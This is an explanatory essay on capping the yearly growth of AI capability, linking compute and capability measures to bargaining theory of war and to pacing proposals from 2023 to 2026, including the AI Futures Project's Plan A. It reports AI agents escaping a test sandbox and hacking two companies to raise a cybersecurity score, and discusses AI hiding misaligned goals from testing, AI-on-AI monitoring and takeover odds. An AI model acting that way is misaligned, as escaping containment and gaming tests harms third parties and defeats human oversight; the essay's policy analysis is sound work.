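# Limiting the yearly growth of AI capability so that rivals can keep renegotiating

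## What a limit on yearly growth is, and why smaller steps might keep bargaining open

A rate cap on artificial intelligence (AI) limits how much AI may grow in a given period, so the permitted amount rises on a schedule. It can apply to the computing power that developers use to train a system, or to what the system can do. A level cap is a fixed ceiling that rises only if the parties agree to change it. Both ideas belong to the 2026 debate about pacing, which means deliberately controlling when developers build more capable systems. Much of that debate concerns safety, particularly whether people can still understand and monitor what they build. The case for a rate cap also draws on the theory of war. AI may change the balance of power between states. The hope is that if no single year changes it very much, rivals can keep renegotiating, and neither has to face a single leap that leaves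 nothing to negotiate.

The table shows the largest training run, in arithmetic operations, that each kind of cap would permit, all starting from 10²⁷. The rate cap in this example allows growth of 58 percent a year. For comparison, the last column extends the fivefold yearly growth since 2020 recorded in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the research group Epoch AI.

| Year | Level cap | Rate cap (58% a year) | No cap (5× a year) |
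|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 9.8 × 10³³ |

The rate cap allows a hundredfold increase over ten years, which the uncapped trend would reach in less than three. Epoch AI expects the trends to hold through 2030, so the table's bottom right entry is a calculation rather than a forecast. The two caps still look much alike after a year or two, but they differ more in what happens when talks stall. Under a level cap, any party can keep the ceiling where it is by refusing to raise it. Under a rate cap, growth continues by default, and a party that wants a halt has to persuade the others.

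### What a cap could measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Training a language model takes about six operations per adjustable parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The starting point in the table is near the top of the current range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion operations, or 10²⁷, according to *New York Times* figures cited in Parekh's *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026). GPT-1, in 2018, took 18 quintillion, about fifty million times fewer. Epoch AI had earlier listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about half Astra's total.

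An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10 to the power 0.2, or about 1.58, which is the 58 percent in the table. OOMs are convenient for schedules because they can be added across years, whereas percentages have to be compounded. Ten years at 0.2 OOMs a year make 2 OOMs, a factor of a hundred. The uncapped trend of fivefold growth a year is about 0.7 OOMs.

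As their methods improve, developers can also get the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and effective compute is training compute adjusted upward to account for it. Under the definition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), if better methods let a developer reach a fixed performance with half the compute needed a year earlier, effective compute has doubled in that year, even on the same chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is about 0.45 OOMs a year from better methods alone.

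If methods kept improving at that pace, effective compute could still nearly triple every year under a level cap on raw training compute. Under the rate cap of 0.2 OOMs, it could grow by about 0.65 OOMs a year, compared with roughly 1.15 with no cap.

But methods might not keep improving at that pace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both yield larger efficiency gains as training runs grow. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be a by-product of growing compute, and a cap on compute would slow it as well.

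A cap could also apply to capability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen at the frontier by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. The pace was 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. A cap of 6 points a year would return progress to the older pace.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed basing common limits partly on it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science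 problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would leave out whatever that stage adds.

The choice of measure matters in practice because training compute no longer closely tracks capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Those models include some that pushed the frontier forward, yet each used less than a tenth of the compute that either cap in the table would allow.

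### The commitment problem

Suppose one state would win a war over some prize seven times out of ten. If the two sides agreed to give it seven tenths of the prize, each would get as much as it could expect to win by fighting, without the losses of war. As long as war is wasteful, there is always some bargain that both sides should prefer to it. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), asked why sensible leaders nevertheless fail to reach one. Part of his answer was that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so misjudge one another. The rest was the commitment problem. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so a deal that is better for both sides can fail because one of them cannot bind itself to honour it once it is stronger.

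A state that is weak today but expects to be strong next year has to promise its rival a good share of everything to come in order to keep the peace now. Next year it will have the power to demand better terms, and it will use it. The rival can foresee this, so it places little value on the promise and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

In Fearon's model, war can start even when neither side is greedy, both know each other's strength and motives perfectly, and both would like to avoid the costs of fighting. Even if the declining state doesn't expect to be attacked, it strikes, Fearon writes, "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side has grown.

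Fearon's main illustration is 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared where it would lead. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy there, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In his view, fear of Russia's growth probably made German leaders more willing to run a risk of war that also had other causes, and he suspects the same of most wars with a preventive motive.

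In the model, a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since this may spare it an attack. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did. A leading AI power that accepted a rate cap would similarly give up speed in return for a rival that feels less need to act now.

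Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to a United States that acquires very powerful AI well before anyone else. They doubt that this lead would let it impose its will on other states, since that would require, among other things, reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level. But they worry that rivals might believe it could, and act first. A promise made today would only partly reassure those rivals. The United States' behavior while other states constrain it may be a poor guide to its behavior without those constraints, and a penalty for breaking the promise that looks heavy now could look trivial after years of AI-driven economic growth.

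Speed makes this worse, because a decisive lead could open up within a short time in an intelligence explosion, the very fast growth that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the prospect of such a lead could make states quick to attack in a crisis. But they also note that Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could thwart an AI-enabled first strike, and that other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before long.

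### One year's shift against the cost of war

According to Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining must fail when the shift in power over one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the sides save by not fighting and can share in a deal. This condition covers Fearon's preventive wars and several other cases.

Suppose a prize yields a benefit of 1 every year, forever. The winner of a war takes the whole prize, but the war destroys a share *d* of it. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*. From next year on, its chance of winning would be *D* higher, at *p* + *D*.

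If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole benefit this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rising state can insist on at least what it could then expect from a war, (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*), so the declining state can keep at most 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*) a year.

To a very patient state, one good year hardly counts beside all the years that follow. It therefore compares the long-run yearly amounts, and prefers war if

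(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*).

The terms in *p* cancel, which leaves

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is the improvement in what the rising state can secure by force. The right side is the surplus, the share of the prize that peace saves each year. The comparison depends only on the size of the step and the destructiveness of war, so it doesn't matter whether the rising state starts out weak or strong.

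Now let war destroy a fifth of the prize, so that *d* = 0.2. The condition becomes 0.8 × *D* > 0.2, and the threshold for *D* is 0.25. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.30 to 0.75 in a single year, a *D* of 0.45. The declining state can expect 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year if it fights at once. If it waits, the rising state can soon insist on 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60, leaving it 0.40. Giving the declining state the entire prize for the first year does not make up the difference, even if it values next year's benefits at only about three quarters of this year's.

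If the same rise is spread over three years, from 0.30 to 0.45, then to 0.60, then to 0.75, each step is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.25. In the first year the declining state can expect 0.56 from fighting. If it waits, the rising state, then at 0.45, could insist on only 0.36 the year after, which leaves the declining state up to 0.64. The declining state can expect 0.44 from fighting and up to 0.52 from waiting in the second year, and 0.32 and up to 0.40 in the third, so each year's shift is small enough for a deal to cover.

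A rate cap is meant to let the power shift happen in steps small enough that the savings from peace can offset each one. A step above the one-period threshold rules out a bargain, but staying below it does not guarantee peace, because a declining state can look beyond next year to where the steps lead, which here is the same 0.75.

The threshold rises quickly as war becomes more destructive. If war destroys only a tenth of the prize, a *D* of 0.11 is enough to make bargaining fail. If it destroys half or more, the threshold reaches 1, which no shift in a probability can exceed. Two states that are sure to ruin each other would therefore pass the test at any speed of AI development. They could fail it if AI makes war look survivable, for instance by letting one side disarm the other.

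Powell's article contains another result that favours small steps. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell takes up, states bargain over land that is a source of military strength, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. If strength rises smoothly with the land a state holds, the states never fight, and the land changes hands through a series of limited concessions. Bargaining can break down where strength jumps, such as at a mountain pass. When war destroys a share *d* of the benefits, Powell calculates that only a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) makes fighting certain, which for *d* = 0.2 is again 0.25. The parallel with AI is limited, because in that model power shifts when the losing side concedes something, and it can refuse. Under a rate cap, AI capability would keep growing to its permitted level whatever the talks produced.

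### Equal growth and relative power

*D* is a change in one side's chance of beating the other, so it depends on relative capability. Nobody knows how a lead in AI translates into a chance of winning a war, but the crude assumption that each side's chance equals its share of the two sides' combined compute is enough to show the mechanism. Two equal rivals start at 0.50 each. If one increases its compute fivefold in a year while the other stands still, its chance rises to 0.83, a *D* of 0.33, which is above the threshold in the example. If a cap limits its growth to 58 percent that year, its chance rises to at most 0.61, a *D* of 0.11. It would have to triple its compute in the year to reach the threshold exactly.

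Both sides usually grow. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. These figures are for stocks of chips, not training runs, but the arithmetic is the same. If the two countries started with 72 units and 10, and both grew by 58 percent a year, they would have about 720 and 100 after five years and about 7,200 and 1,000 after ten. The ratio would stay at 7.2 to 1, but the gap would widen from 62 units to about 6,200.

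A uniform rate cap limits each side to the same percentage growth from its own starting point, so the ranking stays fixed when both grow as fast as allowed. The trailing side may not outpace the leader even if it has the means. A level cap lets it catch up. If the leader is held at the ceiling, a rival that starts 7.2 times lower and grows by 58 percent a year draws level in a little over four years. An agreement could also set one rising ceiling for everybody, as in the table above, under which the trailing side gains ground whenever it grows faster than the ceiling. Two treaties could therefore both cap growth at 58 percent a year and treat the weaker party differently. A leader has an obvious reason to want percentages applied to each side's own base, as its rival does to want a common ceiling.

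If power depends on shares of compute, a constant ratio between rivals keeps the balance of power constant, with the leader's share at 72 out of 82, or 0.88, every year. But some of the abilities that states fear from AI seem to depend on reaching a threshold. Rendall and colleagues mention the worry that AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. If such an ability arrives at some absolute level of capability, the leader reaches it first, even if the ratio stays constant.

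Slower growth puts the trailing side at a disadvantage by lengthening the period in which only the leader has crossed the threshold. If the leader is ahead by 7.2 to 1 and both sides grow by 0.7 OOMs a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after about 1.2 years. At 0.2 OOMs a year, it needs 4.3 years. The slower schedule does give everyone more warning before the threshold and more time to strike a bargain about it. Patell and Guest observe that a rival who expects to catch up needs a promise of restraint to last only until the strategic situation changes. If both sides were capped at 0.2 OOMs a year, that promise would have to hold more than three times as long as it would at 0.7.

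## The case for letting capability grow at a limited rate

Most people who have proposed slower but continuing growth have done so mainly for safety reasons. They want time to learn how to control one generation of AI before anyone builds the next. Some also want to give workers, companies and governments time to get used to what AI can do and protect themselves against it. Stability between rival states is a large part of the argument in only one of the main proposals, a detailed plan that a small American research group published in July 2026.

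### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used to build new models grows. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

Three months later OpenAI extended the idea from compute to capability. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, deals with systems far more capable than even AGI. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted the leading projects to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing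 efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

They did not say what the rate should be or how to measure it. For enforcement, they proposed a new international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It would require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their systems. Tracking compute and energy use could help. Companies could begin by voluntarily following parts of the future rules, and individual countries could adopt them next. Projects well below the threshold would need neither licences nor audits.

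Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for coordination to keep development safe and to help society absorb the new systems smoothly. They wanted governments to take part, but they did not present the yearly limit as a way to keep peace between states.

They also explained why they wanted growth to continue at all. They expected astonishing gains in wealth and quality of life, and they thought trying to stop superintelligence would be risky. Building it gets cheaper each year and more organisations are trying, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Much of this argument also applies to a rate cap, since any limit has to bind every capable developer for as long as it lasts. But developers would give up less under a rate cap than under a halt, so they may be less eager to break it.

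### A target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

Another proposal from 2023 supplied the missing number. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had suggested a growth rate of 0.2 OOMs a year, and the proposal turned his figure into a target for all of humanity. From 2020 to 2050, the largest training runs should grow by less than that. For any given year, the limit is

log₁₀(permitted FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022).

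The schedule sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and raises it by 58 percent a year, so the limit doubles about every 18 months. All operations used to train a model count towards the limit, including those in any later rounds of training.

| Year | Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Models that the limit would first allow |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | (starting point) |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | none of the current frontier models listed below |
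| 2029 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | most of Anthropic's 2026 models, at the latest |
| 2036 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |
| 2037 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁶·⁷, which is 2.7 orders of magnitude above the schedule's starting point. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, reaching that level would take 13.5 years, so the schedule would not have allowed Grok 4 until 2036 or GPT-6 Astra until 2037. GPT-4 had already exceeded the target in 2023, so even then the schedule amounted to a moratorium on larger runs until 2029.

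The starting point therefore matters as much as the growth rate. A cap that grows by the same 58 percent a year but starts from today's frontier of 10²⁷ permits a run of that size in 2026, eleven years earlier. A cap that starts in the past also favours whoever has already exceeded it. Critics pointed out at the time that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have had to accept second-class status until 2029, and some wanted to set the first year's limit at the existing frontier instead. The problem would be worse between states, because the leader could keep using a model that its rival would have to wait years for permission to match.

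Supporters answered that 0.2 OOMs was a target and not yet a policy. They compared it with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C, which gives governments something measurable to aim at and a shared idea of success without telling them which power stations to close. A target for AI could be a similar first step, so the proposal deliberately left open how to measure the growth of training runs. One difference is that the climate goal is a level cap, which limits how warm the planet may get, and nobody has agreed on a permitted rise per decade. One critic took this difference as a reason to prefer a moratorium until researchers understood AI better.

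There is some logic to choosing 0.2. It is about the rate at which training runs grew before 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning. It is also slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years (0.15 OOMs a year). If the compute a dollar buys also grew by 0.15 OOMs a year, a developer at the limit could spend about 12 percent more on its largest run each year.

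Under a fixed ceiling on compute, a training run that breaks the limit gets cheaper every year as chips improve, so more and more organisations can afford one. A ceiling that rises at least as fast as chips improve keeps that price from falling, but dangerous systems still get cheaper to build because better methods get more out of the same compute. One suggested remedy was to cap compute but adjust the cap each year by how much models had improved on a basket of tests, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods.

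Supporters defended the target mostly on safety grounds. Slow growth would leave unused computing capacity that a cheater could exploit, but one supporter thought that problem easier than solving alignment (getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want) in a very short time.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

By 2026 the question was more whether anyone could slow AI development at all than what the yearly rate should be. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet, and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI so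 that society has time to "harden" around new levels of capability. His reason was that people need time to secure the systems they depend on before AI can break into them.

On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, all from people at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). These companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed the letter. So did Sutskever, who helped propose the yearly limit in 2023 and now runs his own company.

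Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort and help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. They were concerned about the automation of AI research but did not ask for a slowdown now. A government that granted their request would still have to decide how fast AI may grow, how to measure that growth, and when to start.

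Going to the government makes sense if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in its headline. Each company might gladly accept a slowdown that applied to all of them, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. Senior people at the two leading companies have continued to back the idea since July. At Anthropic, Kaplan discussed how to measure capability as part of that effort, and Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12.

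In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for Washington. The five state legislators had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They wanted the laboratories to negotiate the framework jointly and independent third parties to be able to verify it. Pacing would continue until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The legislators argued for the framework entirely on safety grounds. They turned to the laboratories because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace legislation.

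Six days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs set out the company's own position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements, along with compatible international standards for when and how development should slow or stop. He says developers should meet safety standards even if doing so slows the growth of capability. He adds that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI builds successive generations of AI by itself, until it can do so safely.

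Lehane's main reason is safety. He also mentions Brockman's idea of a "defenders' window", a period in which the best AI can help people strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. This is another argument for giving society time to adjust. Lehane discusses other countries as partners in setting standards and as competitors for American leadership, but he does not discuss whether slower growth would make war less likely.

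In 2023 OpenAI suggested limiting growth to "a certain rate per year", but the statements of September 2026 make growth depend on a safety test instead. Someone who fears losing control of AI has good reason to prefer the test, because even 58 percent growth may be too much if the next system is dangerous, and there is less reason to hold back a safe one.

Unlike a safety test, however, a schedule lets each rival state estimate in advance how much the other may gain next year, and in Powell's model the size of that gain decides whether a bargain is possible. A safety test doesn't limit the size of gains, so development could stand still for three years and then leap ahead in the fourth, once a developer passes. A government might also suspect that its rival had marked its own test generously. The pacing proposals with the most support inside the industry therefore do little to keep yearly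 power shifts small unless they also include a speed limit.

### Plan A, from declared compute to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit research group, has worked out the most detailed scheme. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, described how a race between the United States and China could end in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do instead, which it calls Plan A. If governments follow it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, the date the scenario otherwise assumes. Thomas Larsen led the work with five co-authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group.

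Plan A is a story told year by year over 90 pages, with supplements on topics such as verification and economics. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) says the group chose this form because most proposals for AI policy prove unworkable when someone tries to write down in detail how they would succeed. The group recommends the plan to American policymakers but does not predict that anyone will follow it.

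In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo ranks the dangers of racing to superintelligence. He puts losing control of AI first and the concentration of power second. A third world war comes next, which he sees as a danger because the balance of power would swing wildly towards whichever country got superintelligence first. Mass unemployment and misuse by small groups follow.

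| Years in the scenario | What governments do | What happens to AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Make companies declare their compute, and halt new training | It stands still while existing models stay in use |
| 2030–2035 | Let research resume in public, under a common ceiling | It rises to the level of the best human experts |
| 2035–2040 | Pause again while researchers work on alignment | It stays at about that level |
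| From 2040 | Gradually loosen the limits | It rises towards superintelligence |

Plan A combines the two kinds of cap. It has a level cap at the start and another from 2035, with five years of controlled growth in between.

Little changes in the scenario's first two years. Congress passes a transparency law with little effect in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown to China, and China accepts. Its leaders fear social upheaval, AI that nobody controls, and what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, adds that China is losing the race and so would benefit from an enforced tie.

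The first step is to find out who has the chips. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, publicly declare their big purchases and sales. Hamamoto explains that the rule first covers companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI compute). Within a year it covers every company with more than about 2,800. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and by the end of 2029 each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

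While this goes on, all new training stops. Companies may still run the models they already have, so customers keep their chatbots and coding agents. Each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm no new training is under way. A complete halt is crude, but inspectors can check it more easily than a limit on how much each company trains. In the scenario, a halt on large-scale AI research lasts about six months. Other countries join the agreement, and by the end of the year most of the world belongs to what is now called the Consortium.

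Research starts again in 2030, and almost all of it is public. The Consortium separates the data centres that develop new models from those that serve customers. Conversations with customers stay private. Outsiders can see the research centres' code, training methods and experiments, and anyone can buy computing time there to run their own experiments. The models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, remain secret, and so does a good part of the training data.

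Publication gives far more people a chance to notice that a company is doing something dangerous. It is also supposed to slow the search for better methods. At present a company that finds a better way to train its models can keep the method secret and profit from it. If rivals could see every method immediately, companies would have less to gain from finding one.

Current models, for example, write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people monitor it, and many researchers would be sorry to lose that. Yet each company has a motive to explore designs whose reasoning nobody can read, in case a competitor develops one first. If all research were open, each company could see that the others were not exploring such designs, and any advantage from doing so would not last.

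This part of the plan is open to doubt, because researchers freely published most of the advances behind today's AI, including Google's transformer, and the field did not slow down. Publication also helps secret projects. The group roughly estimates that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with about 14 percent if researchers had to live and work in sealed data centres. Its members accept the leak because they worry more about badly informed regulators than about secret projects.

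### What grows under Plan A, and how fast

A cap on training compute alone leaves developers free to improve their methods. Under Plan A, regulators instead hold back progress in software and let compute grow until the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s in 2034. Most of the improvement in AI is then supposed to come from larger training runs.

The group prefers growth to come from compute rather than new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm once it is out. Under the plan, each side would even be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement collapsed, though critics doubt this would work.

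Plan A sets a ceiling on AI capability and raises it over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China raise it at the same time and by the same amount, and aim to go as fast as they can without compromising on safety. The ceiling has no fixed yearly rate. Regulators decide on each increase after examining the arguments that the next systems will be safe, so Plan A resembles the safety tests of September 2026 more than the schedule of 2023. Unlike those tests, it doesn't let one rival advance while the other waits.

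Because the ceiling is the same for everybody, those behind can catch up. By design, dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. The United States gives up a lead, and in return no other country gets far enough ahead to threaten it.

Plan A's yearly limit applies to the economy, not to AI capability. In the scenario, AI and robots do more and more of the world's work, and economic output grows by about 50 percent in 2032. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, countries then agree to cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable compute allowances. That is 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, well above the 2023 target of 0.2 OOMs.

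Tradable allowances work like the permits that some governments issue for carbon emissions. Governments cap total compute and hand out or sell permits that add up to the cap. A company that wants more than its share must buy permits from someone who will use less. Trading moves compute to those who will pay most for it without raising the total. Fees for compute and robot permits fund a yearly dividend to every American adult, starting at $45,000 in 2032.

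Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten gives the clearest argument for such a cap based on rivalry between states. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American economy would grow by a quarter relative to China's each year. After ten years, the ratio between them would have shifted in America's favor by a factor of about nine, and the United States could easily crush China. Alexander thinks uncontrolled growth on this scale could start another arms race. If both countries keep to one doubling a year, the relative size of their economies stays the same.

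Of the proposals here, this one comes closest to the argument from the theory of war, but it addresses a different danger. Alexander worries about a gap that opens over a decade, whereas Powell's condition concerns the shift in a single period. In Alexander's example, if the two economies start equal and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, the faster grower's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in the first year. That shift of 0.06 is well below the threshold of 0.25 that applies when war destroys a fifth of the prize. A bargain would be possible each year, but the slower country would still end up at the other's mercy.

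The Consortium also sets each side's share of compute and robots. In the scenario, Hamamoto reports, the United States receives 35 percent, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. The United States now has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and the agreed shares would reduce that to 1.75 times. If power were proportional to compute, the American chance of winning would fall from 0.88 to 0.64. Most of the shift in power would then come from the deal itself, and American leaders would have to accept that shift in advance.

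Growth stops again in 2035, when AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field. The group picks this level because it thinks people can still contain such systems without fully trusting them. The AIs work inside guarded data centres, AIs from other companies monitor them, and teams of testers keep trying to break the safeguards. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs spend the pause on alignment research, and by 2039 people are beginning to trust them. Regulators loosen the limits in 2040. If alignment were still unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

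### Why not simply stop?

The group is sympathetic to a complete halt and thinks it might turn out better than Plan A. It recommends limited growth because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. During a halt, alignment researchers would have only existing systems to study and to help them, so by the time the race resumed they would have made less progress than under Plan A.

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives several reasons to think time is limited. START and New START, the arms treaties between the United States and Russia, lasted a few decades in total, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also expects about 1.5 percent of the world's chips to escape the inspectors, and the group calculates that a country could use them to gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving,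 and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can't find everyone who might be doing it. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce.

Each of these is a reason to finish within a decade or two, and together they limit how slow a rate cap should be. The 2023 schedule allows only tenfold growth in five years. If an agreement is likely to last about fifteen years, that growth would take a third of that time.

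Kokotajlo tells those who want to go faster that a few months will not be enough to solve alignment. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says an AI whose goals had gone wrong might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so developers cannot rely on testing to find faults. He expects them to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. He would not trust human researchers to solve alignment by themselves in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years.

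According to Hamamoto, Eli Lifland, another member of the group, expects that under Plan A about six years would pass between AI that can do a programmer's work and AI that could take over from humanity. In a race at nearly full speed, he expects about one. Safety researchers would put in roughly a million person-years under Plan A, compared with 200 in the race. These are guesses, but the difference in research effort would still be large even if either number were far off.

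Supporters also think continued growth makes an agreement easier to accept, because there is more to share. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the slower world's economy still grows faster than any in history, though only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

Hamamoto reports criticism from James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who doubts that economic growth of 50 percent in one year belongs in any realistic scenario. Even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. If Pethokoukis is right, there is less wealth to share, so countries have less to gain from keeping to the deal. But slower progress would also weaken the case for urgent restrictions. Alexander concedes this, saying he is wrong about everything if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in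 the 2040s.

### The group's own odds

Five members of the group put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent, Hamamoto reports. All five think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely course, at 25 to 50 percent. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

They do not think Plan A is safe either. Lifland estimates that if governments attempted it from early 2029, there would be a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 percent chance of a great future. For the race, his estimates are 25 and 10 percent. Individual members' estimates for avoiding takeover under Plan A range from 70 to 81 percent. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates, since even the most optimistic implies a 19 percent chance of takeover alone. Lifland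 says he has very little confidence in the exact figures and much more in the ranking.

Since July the group has become more open to starting with domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers build largely on American advances and would slow down as well. This approach wouldn't require waiting for a treaty, but for a time only the United States would be under any limit, and its government would have to judge how long it could accept that.

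## The case for a fixed ceiling or a halt instead

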